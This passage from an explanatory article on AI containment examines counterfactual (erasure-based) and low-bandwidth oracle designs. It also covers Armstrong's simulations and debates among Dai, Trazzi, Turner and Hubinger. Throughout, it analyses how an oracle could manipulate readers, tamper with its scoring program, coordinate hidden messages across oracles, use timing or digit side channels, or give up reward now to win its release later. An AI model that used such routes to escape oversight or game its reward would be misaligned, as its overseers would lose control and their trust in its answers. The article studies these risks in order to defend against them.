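Turner is right that erasure doesn't replace a secure box, but it does make containment easier, because a program that subtracts one number from another is much harder to attack than a person, who can be frightened, flattered or bribed.

The record the judge uses to score the oracle must also be accurate. The oracle predicts what the till will show, so if the till misses one sale in twenty, the forecast will be about 5 per cent below the baker's true sales. Dai raised a more serious version of this problem. The oracle may foresee that a hostile AI or government will control its reward by the time its answer is scored, and then the highest-scoring answer is whatever that party would reward. A long prediction horizon leaves more time for such a party to take control.

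Isolation matters because the equation 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) fails if an erased answer leaks. For ordinary forecasts, a small leak does little damage. If one erased answer in a hundred leaked in the toy market, the self-confirming answer for the company with a baseline of 6 would be about 6.02. But the escape message might work even if its only reader were a technician who glanced at the wrong log file.

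Physical barriers also block only causal influence. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle might consider any kind of dependence between its answer and the world, including what its answer reveals about things it cannot affect. Suppose many similar oracles exist. One of them might reason that if it writes an escape message, the others have probably done so too, and that one that has already escaped may be about to set its score. Its answer is then evidence about F even though nobody has read it. To rule this out, designers need to control how the oracle reasons as well as where its answer goes.

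### Reward that stops when the episode does

The argument so far assumes that the oracle is episodic, meaning that it values only the reward for the current episode. An oracle that also valued later rewards could accept a reward of 0 today and use its answer to get itself released next week, so shutting it down before the baker reads the answer would achieve little.

Having the oracle describe a world where nobody reads its answer does not by itself protect us, because the oracle could still choose its words for their effect in the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is imaginary but may still pick an answer that will impress the friends.

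Armstrong answers that the designers write the reward and can write it for one episode at a time. This is less simple for a trained system. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer imagined a training method that completely scrambles a model whenever it fails an episode and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current episode, but the models that survive for a long time are those that keep succeeding, and one way to keep succeeding is to make future episodes easier. Christiano replied that such a method in effect ignores the boundaries between episodes, and that most methods in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. Ofer agreed that the example does not apply to the usual way of training neural networks, but thought it might still apply to methods modelled on evolution.

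### Who controls the erasure

The derivation replaced P(E | o) with ε, which assumes that the answer doesn't influence the draw. If the oracle can influence it, the zero reward for answers that people read becomes a problem. Negative squared error is never above zero, so an oracle scored this way gets a negative reward in nearly every erasure and zero when someone reads its answer, which gives it an incentive to get its answers read.

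In the cake example, the accurate answer of 15 has an expected reward of −25 × 0.01, or −0.25. Suppose answering 10 would cut the chance of an erasure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That answer's expected reward would be −50 × 0.001, or −0.05, so the worse forecast would have the higher expected reward.

Adding 100 to every score reverses the incentive. An accurate answer then earns 75 in an erasure and nothing otherwise, so the oracle gains by making erasures more frequent. If answering 10 doubled their probability, it would earn 50 × 0.02 = 1, compared with 0.75 for the accurate answer. Adding 25 would work, because the accurate answer would average 0 and no other answer could average more. But the right amount differs from question to question, and the designer has to know in advance how uncertain the outcome is to set it.

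It is easier to stop the oracle from influencing or predicting the draw. The device should make the draw after the oracle has committed itself to an answer, using randomness that the oracle cannot predict. Predicting the draw would do harm even if the oracle could not influence it. An oracle that knew its answer would be read would earn 0 whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to prefer an accurate forecast to an escape message. If it had any doubt, accuracy would still slightly raise its expected reward.

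In theory, the oracle's best answer is the same for any positive erasure probability ε. But when the other assumptions hold only approximately, a very small ε leaves the oracle with little incentive to be honest. Suppose erasures happen once in 1,000 episodes and a manipulative answer would score 25 points worse than an honest one. Giving the manipulative answer then lowers the oracle's expected reward by 0.025. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shutdown fails and a manipulated reader later delivers a reward of 100, the manipulative answer gains about 0.1, four times the loss.

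### The cost in scored answers

An oracle gets one scored answer for every 1/ε episodes on average. If a baker asks one question a week and the chance of erasure is one in a hundred, she waits almost two years on average for each scored answer. Raising the chance to one in ten shortens the wait to ten weeks, but she loses one forecast in ten on average. Questions about distant events take even longer to score, because the event has to happen first.

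This matters a great deal for a system that has to learn from its scores, but little for the oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, which is already brilliant and only needs a reason to be honest. Rubi and Johannes describe the training as expensive and time-consuming, and note that it gives up opportunities to learn useful information, since the oracle learns nothing from what happens after people read an answer. Dai's post treats erased episodes as randomly selected training examples, which connects the design to ordinary machine learning.

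The idea does not require rewards. Armstrong later gave a version for sequence predictors, in which the program predicts as if it had received a message announcing an erasure.

### Answers about a world without the answer

The other drawback is that the oracle does not predict what will happen to the person who reads its answer. In *Contest*, Armstrong says that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us" because it concerns a world we don't live in. The oracle tells the baker 149, which is the number of loaves she would sell after making 180. If she responds by making only 149, she will run out on about half of all Saturdays and sell an average of just under 142.

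For some purposes, the right question is what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. Suppose an oracle predicts a 90 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse by spring, so engineers repair it and it stands. The forecast was correct about the world in which nobody had warned them, which is what they needed to know. An eclipse happens whether or not anyone reads the forecast, so the answer is the same in both worlds. The design is weakest when the outcome depends mostly on how people react to the forecast. It removes the oracle's incentive to cause a bank run, but if the bank is likely to fail anyway, publishing an honest forecast can still start one.

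Erasure has the advantage of changing very little, since the world in which the machine erases an answer is the same as the one in which it doesn't until the moment of the draw. Rubi and Johannes consider more drastic alternatives. An oracle could predict a world in which it did not exist, but people there would have a strong reason to build another one and ask it the same question. It could predict a world in which nobody can build oracles, but that world would be very unlike ours, and designers have no way to produce training examples from it. It could also predict what would happen if people instead read a fixed set of probabilities from a simpler oracle. This stays close to the real world and still gives the oracle no self-confirming answer to aim for, though somebody has to choose the simpler oracle.

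Others would rather have the oracle describe the world in which people read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, starts from performative predictions, which change the probability of the outcome they are about. He accepts this influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it. But he worries that several answers may each hold true once announced, and that any rule for choosing among them gives the system a way to steer events. He proposes removing the choice by letting the answer be a set of values. Readers then learn about the real world, but the answer is less definite than the single number that erasure provides.

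## The low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list of permitted answers, which limits what it can write. It suits someone who wants predictions about the real world, where people read the answer and act on it. They then reward the oracle based on what happens next. Armstrong calls this "the obvious design". He earlier called it the on-policy oracle because its answers are about the world it expects to see.

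Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle still has an incentive to influence its readers. The design limits its ability to do so.

### How many messages are too many

One bit is enough to answer "yes" or "no", and n bits allow 2ⁿ different messages, so 5 bits allow 32 and 20 bits allow just over a million. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions restricting an oracle to yes-or-no answers as a form of "epistemic capability control", alongside physical containment.

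If the shortest dangerous message, such as one that would persuade somebody to release the oracle, is K bits long, an oracle that can send fewer than K bits cannot send it. Armstrong points out that most messages shorter than K bits would be gibberish like "LyGqz1ve3b", so instead of permitting them all, he prefers a list L of answers that people have written in advance, with the number of entries, |L|, far below 2ᴷ. The entries can be long, because the oracle only chooses among them. If the baker replaces "yes" and "no" with two paragraphs of her own, the oracle still contributes one bit.

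Suppose one message in a billion is dangerous. An oracle that can send any 40-bit message has about 1.1 trillion to choose from. Some 1,100 of them are dangerous, and an oracle that wants one can pick it. Now suppose people draw 1,000 messages at random and let the oracle choose only from those. If a fraction p of all messages is dangerous and the list has m entries, the chance that it contains at least one dangerous message is

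1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ mp

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one entry is dangerous cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each entry. Here mp is one in a million. If no entry on the list is dangerous, the oracle can do no harm of this kind, however intelligent it is.

Nobody knows K or p. Armstrong notes that K could be very small if the box is badly built and easy to hack, or very large if the oracle has to convince a big group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm if it were malevolent. But people could not check the reply without risking that harm, so they would have no sound way to reward it.

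Estimating p is just as hard. People also put options on a useful list because the choice between them matters, so the list is not a random sample. For example, a list of places to send an army contains no gibberish, and several of its entries might be disastrous.

Experiments could show how much harm short messages do in a narrow setting. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a chess player an adviser much stronger than she is. The adviser wants her either to win or to lose, and she knows only the probability of each. Experimenters could let it suggest one move or several, or give reasons, and see when she does best to ignore it. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits, which is enough for a hostile adviser to suggest a move that looks good but loses the game a few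 turns later.

Miller and colleagues published this as a proposal, hoping somebody would build the advisers. They call the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude they could handle a far more general one. The results would also provide little information about K, because losing at chess does not involve letting an AI out of a box.

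### The harm one bit can do

Limiting the length of an oracle's answers can do little to prevent harm if the question is badly chosen, as Oesterheld and colleagues' formula for a bank run shows. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and the oracle may answer only "yes" or "no". Readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 100 per cent and "no" as a forecast of 0. Under the formula, the real chance of failure is 94.6 per cent after "yes" and 8.1 per cent after "no". If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is 0.946 for "yes" and 0.919 for "no". The oracle therefore answers "yes" and almost certainly ruins a bank that would probably have survived a "no".

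Whether the answer "yes" is dangerous depends on the question and on what readers are ready to do when they see it. People who write a list of answers therefore have to ask what would happen if they acted on each one. Armstrong included a harmless example among the sample questions in *Contest*, asking which of his friends would surprise him most in the next fortnight. He reckoned that the oracle would have "three bits or so of optimisation power", about enough to pick one friend out of eight. He also observed that none of these friends was particularly important to the world, which probably contributes more to safety than the small number of bits.

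Another proposal was to have the oracle pick the best plan from a list that people had written, and then reward it according to how judges later rated the consequences. This could be dangerous even if every plan on the list were sensible and harmless to read. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to emerge and one of the plans would stop it, the oracle would do better to recommend a different plan, because the hostile AI could then take over and give the oracle the maximum reward.

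A poorly chosen reward can be as harmful as a poorly chosen question. One entrant wanted an oracle to design a new material by naming up to seven ingredients, with percentages, from a list of elements and compounds. People would make the material, auction the rights and base the reward on the price. Someone replied that the oracle would do best to invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it from one another. This answer format is also much less restrictive than it looks. Even if the list contained only the 118 known elements, choosing seven of them and dividing 100 per cent between them in whole numbers would take more than 60 bits.

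### Rewarding a choice

The list tells the oracle what it may answer, but the reward determines what the question means. Suppose an investor lists five companies and wants to know whose shares will do best this year. The oracle names company o, and at the end of the year the investor ranks all five by performance. If r(o) is the rank of the named company, Armstrong suggests the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

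The best performer scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. An investor who cares mostly about finding the winner can use 1/r(o) instead.

| Final rank of the named company | Evenly spaced reward | Reward of 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two rewards can lead to different answers. Suppose a mining company is equally likely to finish first or last, and a water company is sure to finish second. With the evenly spaced reward, the oracle expects 0.5 for naming the mining company and 0.75 for naming the water company, so it names the water company. With the 1/r reward, it expects 0.6 for the mining company and 0.5 for the water company, so it names the mining company.

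People also see the low-bandwidth oracle's answer and can judge the outcome afterwards, so the question can be vague, whereas the counterfactual oracle needs a precisely defined one. Armstrong describes goals of the kind "I'll know it works when I see it". The oracle doesn't need a definition of success if it can predict how its users will reward each answer.

His main example is a list of 1,000 research projects. A funder wants the most promising one but cannot afford to run them all, and running only the oracle's choice would leave nothing to compare it with. So the funder pays for the recommended project and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if the recommended one turns out better.

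This comparison gives the same expected reward as the ranking formula. If the recommended project is the rth best of |L|, then |L| − r of the remaining |L| − 1 projects are worse, so the chance that it beats a random rival is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1). For the tenth-best of 1,000 projects this is 990/999, or about 99 per cent. The funder therefore gives the oracle the same incentive as a complete ranking would, but has to compare only two projects. The drawback is that good choices differ little in expected reward. Naming the tenth-best project instead of the best lowers it by less than 0.01.

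The judges may also be biased if they know which project the oracle recommended. They may expect more of it, and the researchers working on it may try harder. The oracle can foresee this and may gain by choosing a project whose success depends on enthusiasm. An entrant in *Contest* proposed a blind version for a list of a million experiments. The oracle ranks them all, but a program keeps the ranking hidden and picks three at random. People run those three, and independent experts rank them by how much practical knowledge they produced. After the experts finish, the program reveals the oracle's ten favourites, in random order, and which of the three the oracle had ranked highest and lowest. The oracle earns a reward only if its ranking agrees with the experts'.

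The ten names carry more than 170 bits, so this answer is not low-bandwidth in any ordinary sense. The protection comes from the order of events, as in an erasure. People see the names after the experts have finished, too late to affect the score. But blinding does not make the experts better judges, so the oracle still scores higher by favouring experiments that look more valuable than they are.

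### Questions that survive being answered

Some questions are much safer than others for an oracle whose answers people read. Armstrong calls a question top answer preserving if the answer that would earn the most when nobody hears it is also the one that earns the most when announced. Write φ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. The top answer without an announcement is

o = argmax over o′ in L of 𝔼(R(o′) | φ)

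where "argmax" means the option that makes the expression largest. The question is top answer preserving if the same o is also

argmax over o′ in L of 𝔼(R(o′) | o′)

The first expression compares all the options in a world where the oracle makes no announcement, while the second compares them by evaluating each one in the world where the oracle has named it.

Questions about the past usually meet this condition. If a laboratory already holds samples from eight flour deliveries and one is contaminated, naming a delivery cannot change which one is contaminated. A question about the future can also meet it when announcing the answer has only a small effect. Suppose a baker asks which of her loaves will sell best this month, and rewards the oracle with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without advice she would sell 60 rye, 40 seeded and 35 white loaves a day. She puts the named loaf in the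 window, which adds 10 sales. Naming rye raises its sales to 70. Naming seeded would raise its sales only to 50, and naming white only to 45, both still behind rye's 60, so the oracle's best answer is still rye.

The condition fails when naming an option makes it happen. Suppose an oracle must say which of two companies' shares will rise more, again for a reward of 1 or 0. With no announcement, a large company has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a small one has 20 per cent. When the oracle names a company, readers buy its shares. Their purchases barely move the large company's price, so its chance rises only to 85 per cent, but they push up the small company's price enough to raise its chance to 95 per cent. The oracle names the small company because that gives it the best chance of a reward, even though the small company would probably have lost without the announcement.

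Armstrong considers questions about which stocks will rise to be among the worst for this design, even though he used one to explain the reward. In a sample question in *Contest*, the oracle names one of 1,000 companies and the programmer invests in it "discreetly". This reduces the problem only if the investment is too small to move the price and nobody else learns the answer.

In a small experiment, Armstrong trained a neural network to choose from lists like these. The experiment used his toy market of 26 companies, whose average profits fall by 1 with each letter of the alphabet. Each time, the network saw 14 companies drawn at random and had to name the most profitable. In one version, naming a company had no effect. In the other, it raised that company's profit by 10 if the company was A, C, E and so on, and cut it by 10 otherwise.

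Suppose a list contains B and E but not A, C or D. Without an announcement, B's profit is 22 and E's is 19. If the network names B, B's profit falls to 12 and the answer is wrong, but if it names E, E's profit rises to 29 and the answer is right. To do well in this market, a network must therefore account for the effects of its own answers. The network was less accurate in this version than in the one without reactions. Armstrong attributes this to the harder task, since without reactions the network only had to find the earliest letter. With a longer or shorter list, the network could still have learned from its training data that naming a company changes the result.

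### Splitting one question between two oracles

A short list of answers limits what anyone can ask. Someone might try to get around this by dividing a question with many possible answers among several oracles, each with a list short enough to be safe. Suppose a flour merchant has 1,024 sacks on 32 pallets, 32 to a pallet, and one sack is contaminated. He uses two oracles limited to 5 bits each, so each chooses from 32 answers. The first names the pallet and the second names the sack's position on it. Together they choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 answers.

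If no 5-bit message is dangerous but some 10-bit message is, two oracles that each send 5 bits may together send a dangerous message. The danger arises when the merchant waits for both answers, opens one sack and rewards both oracles according to what he finds. Neither oracle can then earn a reward from its own half alone. If the two halves together form a message that gets both oracles released with the maximum reward, each has a reason to supply its half.

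The oracles can do this without communicating. Armstrong explains why with a puzzle in which a woman faces 100 doors, one hiding a prize and 99 hiding traps. A dangerous message takes 6 bits, so she lets each of two oracles name only one digit of the door's number. A digit has ten possible values, enough to carry 3 bits, so two digits can carry all 6. If the first oracle has sent half of the message, the second gains by finishing it. The first can foresee this, so it gains by sending its half. Some theories of rational choice would allow cooperation even without such predictions.

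The remedy is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. In the puzzle, Armstrong replaces the 100 doors with ten, each leading to ten more, and puts a sign behind the correct first door. The woman goes through the door that the first oracle names, sees the sign, rewards the oracle and ends its episode before asking about the second door. Similarly, the flour merchant can test a mixture of flour from the whole pallet. If the mixture is contaminated, he rewards the first oracle and then asks the second for the position of the sack.

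The merchant still receives 10 bits in total. But the first oracle would lose its reward by sending half of a dangerous message and would gain nothing from it within its own episode, so it names the right pallet. The second oracle then has only its own 5 bits and no half-written message to complete.

This works only for questions whose parts people can check separately. One test can show whether a pallet contains bad flour, but no single test shows whether a group of 32 research projects contains the best of 1,024. Checking one part at a time is also slow. A choice among a million options takes four 5-bit answers, and if each takes a year to check, the last reward arrives after four years.

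### What the short list depends on

The design assumes that every listed answer is safe in the circumstances where people will read it. It also requires an episodic oracle. Otherwise, the oracle could give up some reward now to send part of a dangerous message, and send the rest later. A 1,000-bit message would fit into 200 five-bit answers.

Miller and colleagues describe a game that shows how checking answers one at a time can fail without this assumption. A player opens two of many doors and gets advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing. If the first piece of advice leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give away the great prize just to make her miss the small one. Suppose another door hides a trap that works only if she opens it second and does more harm than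 the great prize does good. A hostile adviser now gains by leading her to the great prize first and the trap second, so she can't trust the second answer even after finding the first one correct. An episodic adviser would have no reason to sacrifice anything on the first door to influence what happens at the second.

If an oracle cares only slightly about later episodes, Armstrong suggests making it lose more reward for dishonesty. People can do this by shortening the list and choosing questions that have one clearly best answer. If the best answer earns 0.95 and the runner-up 0.94, an oracle that names the runner-up as part of a coded message loses only 0.01, so even a faint interest in later episodes could be enough to motivate it. If the runner-up earns 0.50, the oracle loses 0.45. The same reasoning supports limiting the number of digits in a counterfactual oracle's forecast, since the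 oracle could hide a message in digits that hardly affect its score.

The oracle must also be unable to send more distinct messages than the list has entries. If it can choose when to reply during an hour, and people see the time to the second, it can give each answer at 3,600 different times. With a list of 32, that makes 115,200 distinguishable messages, or nearly 17 bits instead of 5. Silence is another message if the oracle is free not to reply. Once designers find such side channels, they can close them by requiring an answer and showing it at a fixed time in a fixed format.

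The biggest drawback is that people must think of the possible answers before they ask. The oracle can choose the best of 1,000 projects, but it cannot suggest a better one that isn't on the list. The advantage is that its users see every answer and can score each one, while the counterfactual oracle gets a score only when its answer is erased.

### Bounding the oracle's influence on an answer

Some participants in *Contest* looked for ways to allow richer answers while still limiting how much of the answer the oracle controls. That control depends on how many choices the oracle has, not on how long the answer is. Armstrong pointed out that a correct mathematical proof can hide a message in unnecessary steps. One suggestion was to demand the shortest proof, together with a proof that no shorter one exists. If there is only one shortest proof, the oracle has no choice about what to write,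 even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

A more general sketch starts with a random process that produces each possible answer s with probability π(s). The oracle may choose its own probabilities, but it must prove to a simple checking program that it will give each s with probability at most c · π(s). If the random process produces a dangerous answer with probability p, summing this bound over all the dangerous answers shows that the oracle produces one with probability at most cp.

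This generalizes the earlier argument about random lists. An oracle choosing from m answers drawn at random can give s only if s is on the list, which has probability at most m · π(s), so a random list satisfies the condition with c = m. When c = 1, the oracle has to reproduce the random process exactly and can choose only whether to answer, which amounts to one bit. Each doubling of c adds another bit.

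The inequality is sound, but it limits only how much worse the oracle can make the odds and does not show that p is small. Its proposer worried about questions that call for a computer program, because careful people might write a safe one, but a random program that met the same requirements might be unsafe. The proposer also warned against raising c every time the oracle fails to answer, because an oracle that can cooperate with itself across episodes could then gain more freedom by refusing.

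The same commenter borrowed another limit from differential privacy, a set of methods for answering questions about confidential records without revealing much about any one person. Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts 100 messages that people might send from the future, and a hostile AI wrote ten of them. Nobody reads the messages, and a program releases only a summary, such as how many sound panicked. The program adds enough random noise that changing any one message multiplies the probability of each possible result by at most 1.01. Changing all ten multiplies it by at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10. If a harmful result had a one in a million chance without the hostile messages, it has at most about a 1.1 in a million chance with them.

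Here too, the mathematics limits only the change in risk, and the original risk remains unknown. The noise also destroys most of the detail that makes a predicted message useful. Another participant objected that the method would rule out many desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all the ones he had suggested. The proposer's best example in reply was a set of predicted share prices. A program would use them to work out a trading plan that makes money even if some of the prices are fake.

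## The 2019 simulations and the translation into supervised learning

In 2019 Armstrong tested both designs on a small forecasting problem, alongside two oracles without any protection. At each step an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, an outcome y follows, and the oracle's loss is the squared error (x − y)². Later that year Wei Dai described the counterfactual oracle as a form of ordinary machine learning, which started a dispute about what such training would produce.

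### Four oracles in one small world

As before, f(x) is the average outcome once the oracle has announced x, and g(x) is the standard deviation of the outcome. Armstrong chose

f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1

f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1

f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1

The predictions −2 and 4 are self-confirming. A forecaster who starts near 4 and keeps adjusting towards the outcomes will close in on it, since announcing 3.9 gives an average outcome of 4.08, and announcing 4.08 gives 3.93. A forecaster who starts near −2 moves away from it. Announcing −2.1 gives −2.2, announcing −2.2 gives −2.4, and the predictions keep falling.

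The outcome does not vary for predictions up to −2.5. Its standard deviation is 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and equals the prediction x above 1. Armstrong also placed a "cheating" answer in a tiny region around 2.5, where the loss is zero. It represents an output that hacks the scoring or tricks a person, much like the escape output e. The lowest loss without cheating is 0.25, at a prediction of −2.5, where the outcome is always −3.

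One of the unprotected oracles, which Armstrong calls deluded, does not account for its own influence. It starts at a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps, it ended at 4 in 69.3 per cent of runs, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7 per cent it ended at the lower limit of −5, with a loss of 9, and without that limit it would have kept sinking indefinitely. Three tenths of the permitted range lies below −2, so the starting point explains most of the split. More data also made the deluded oracle worse, since its loss was lower in its early steps than after it had settled.

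The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends the first 1,000 steps trying them in turn and the remaining 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs and −3 in the rest. Both have an expected loss of 1, so the choice between them depended on chance in the trial phase.

Armstrong then ran the same procedure with 101 possible answers, spaced 0.1 apart. This oracle found the cheating answer and gave it every time for the rest of the run.

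At each step, the counterfactual oracle has a 10 per cent chance of an erasure, which replaces its announcement with 0. It averages outcomes as the deluded oracle does, but uses only those that followed an erasure. Those average 1, so it settles on 1. Announcing the cheating answer, 2.5, would not help it, because that answer affects the outcome only when somebody sees it.

| Oracle | Final answer | Average outcome when people see the answer | Expected loss |
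|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Deluded (30.7%) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| 11 options (50.3%) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 11 options (49.7%) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| 101 options | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 1 after an erasure, 2 otherwise |

Armstrong gave the counterfactual oracle's loss as (x − 1)², which falls to 0, but this omits the variance of the outcome. The expected squared error after an erasure is (x − 1)² + 1, so even the best forecast has an expected loss of 1. The omission doesn't change which answer is best, because the extra 1 is the same for every answer, but it makes the counterfactual oracle look more accurate than the 11-option oracle when the two are equally accurate.

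The 11-option oracle was safe only because its list contained only whole numbers, which excluded 2.5. If Armstrong had allowed halves as well, the list would have had 21 entries and the oracle would have cheated. Safety therefore depends on which answers are on the list as well as how many. A list containing only 0 and 2.5 is more dangerous than the 101-answer list with 2.5 removed. A short list helps when nobody knows which answer is bad, since 11 answers drawn at random from the 101 would include 2.5 only about 11 per cent of the time.

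A safe list also does not prevent ordinary manipulation. Suppose y is a company's profit in millions. If the oracle announced 4, the company would make 4 million on average. But the oracle announces −2 or −3, because losses are easier to predict in this example, and the company loses 2 or 4 million.

The 101-option oracle discovered the cheating answer by trying it, about ten times in each run. If that answer were a real escape message, trying it once would be enough for the oracle to escape. An oracle that learns by testing every option therefore needs every option on its list to be safe to test, including those it will later reject.

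The substitute for an erased answer also needs to be chosen carefully. If the machine had shown −3 instead of 0, the outcome would have been −4 every time, and the counterfactual oracle would have learned to answer −4.

Armstrong drew the curves himself, so the simulation illustrates his theory but could hardly have refuted it. It does show that the deluded oracle and the counterfactual oracle run the same learning procedure and differ only in which outcomes they learn from, which is easy to miss in the mathematics of rewards.

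### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

In supervised learning, the known correct answer to each question is called its label. The program computes a loss from the distance between its guess and the label, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the loss a little smaller. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter.

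In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (September 2019), Dai argued that a counterfactual oracle is a kind of supervised learner. An erasure means that the random device has picked the episode for training.

The labels must be independent of the oracle's output, so nobody may see that output before the label is set. People may see the question and even write the label, which allows questions that a device such as a till or thermometer couldn't answer. A translation agency, for example, could pick one document in a hundred at random, have a human translate it without seeing the oracle's version, and use a program to measure how much the two translations differ.

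Dai's oracle also never stops learning. If a supermarket opens across the road from the bakery and sales fall, the oracle learns the new level from the erased weeks that follow. Dai warned that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusted, "possibly in a malign way".

### What random selection guarantees

Most developers collect data, train a model on it and then use the model on cases that may differ from those in the data. If all the baker's records come from summer, when sunny weekends bring tourists, the oracle may learn to associate sunshine with high bread sales and then greatly overestimate sales for a sunny Saturday in January.

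Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by Christiano, removes the difference by making any case a possible training case and choosing only after the system has answered. Write T = 1 if the device selects an episode and T = 0 if it doesn't, and let B be any feature of the question and answer together, such as a forecast above 200 loaves. If the draw ignores both the question and the answer, then

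P(B | T = 1) = P(B | T = 0)

The oracle cannot predict which episodes will be drawn for scoring, so whatever it does in those episodes, it does equally often in the episodes where people read the answer.

This lets a developer draw conclusions from a sample. If one answer in a hundred had some visible fault, the chance that 300 scored answers would all be free of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if only one answer in a million had the fault, almost certainly none of the 300 would have it. Sampling therefore gives a strong guarantee against faults that do harm by being common, but only a weak one against an escape message, which needs to work only once.

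It also covers only the answers, not their consequences. The oracle in Armstrong's simulation outputs 1 whether or not its answer will be erased, but 1 is a good forecast only if the answer is erased. A score can reveal only the faults it measures, so an oracle that hid a message in the last digits of an accurate forecast would score well in both training and use.

Christiano thought random selection was more than most systems needed, and said he would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose their training cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator. He valued the idea as evidence that supervised learning could in principle scale to very powerful systems. Before he thought of it, he had thought training by people was unlikely to be a suitable part of the definition of correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI.

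Dai was less confident, and called it "wrong or misleading" for Armstrong and O'Rourke to claim that their designs were safe. Besides the danger that a hostile party might one day control the reward, he worried that the oracle might conclude it was in a simulation whose operators would later change the labels, and give an answer that served those operators. He also worried that an oracle asked to predict what a person would do might only approximate that person, and that the approximation might act like a capable person with different values.

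### The answers of an untrained oracle

Michaël Trazzi raised more practical problems the same year. An oracle that starts out knowing nothing has to learn from rewards that arrive in only a small share of episodes. Until it has learned, its answers are close to random and people read most of them, so one might by chance be an escape message. Others replied that the chance was infinitesimal and that nothing in the training encouraged such a message.

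Which of them is right depends on how rare dangerous messages are. Suppose the oracle needs 10,000 scored answers and erasures happen one time in a hundred. People will read about 990,000 answers while it learns. If one random answer in a billion is dangerous, the chance that they read a dangerous one is about 0.1 per cent, but if one in a million is dangerous, the chance is 63 per cent. Developers can easily avoid this risk by erasing every answer until the oracle is competent, and only then letting people read some answers. Dai suggested training of this kind followed by continued learning, and Trazzi agreed that it should work.

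Trazzi also objected to giving a reward of 0 when people read the answer, because a learner might treat the zeros as information. This can happen if an oracle keeps the average reward of each answer it has tried, with negative squared error as the score. An answer it has tried 50 times has a 61 per cent chance of never having coincided with an erasure. In that case its average is 0, the highest possible, and it ranks above any answer with a real score, however accurate. Dai asked why the oracle could not skip episodes in which people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. According to Trazzi, Armstrong thought the zeros would at worst slow the learning. The problem does not arise in Armstrong's own simulations, because his programs learn only from erasures.

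Trazzi thought these repairs reduced the design to training a model in isolation and then using it, which was nothing new. Dai answered with Christiano's point that a model trained once on old data has no protection when conditions change.

### Tampering with the score

Alex Turner had objected that the scoring program is a physical system that the oracle might attack. Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained models acquire goals, replied that gradient descent would not train a model to do this. He thought the danger was an inner alignment problem, which concerns whether a trained model pursues its training objective or a different one that fits the training data equally well.

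The slope that gradient descent follows supports the first half of his reply. With the label y stored as a fixed number, the slope of the loss (x − y)² as x changes is

2(x − y)

If the outcome really depends on x, the slope of the expected loss is

2(x − f(x)) · (1 − f′(x)) + 2g(x) · g′(x)

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. The terms with f′ and g′ are the ones that would reward the oracle for shifting the outcome or making it less variable, and training on stored labels leaves them out. Averaging past outcomes, as the deluded oracle does, is the same as following the simpler slope in ever smaller steps. That oracle drifted to a loss of 16 when a loss of 0.25 was available, because nothing in its procedure ever compared the two. It was a poor forecaster, but it had no tendency to manipulate anyone.

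The gradient shows how training changes a model at each step, but the finished model may still have a goal that no step selected against. Dai compared a model that tries to make its forecast close to the label with one that tries to make the scoring program record a small loss. The two give identical answers in every training episode without tampering, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by their scores and would have to look inside the model. If the second model succeeded in tampering, it would record a loss of zero and gradient descent would stop correcting it. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in any other way or copies itself to another computer.

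Hubinger is right that a better scoring program would not resolve the issue. But even with his reply, the design's safety depends on solving a problem that erasure does not help solve. Dai came to think this problem was harder than he had first supposed, since even the model whose objective is to keep its forecast close to the label might try to change the label. Rubi and Johannes later classified the ways oracles that fit the same data can differ.

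Turner also objected more broadly to the design, which he saw as a contest of engineering skill against a superintelligent opponent. He preferred proposals that would make the AI less inclined to oppose people. Another participant asked which part of AI safety was not such a contest.

### Whether training favours models that look ahead

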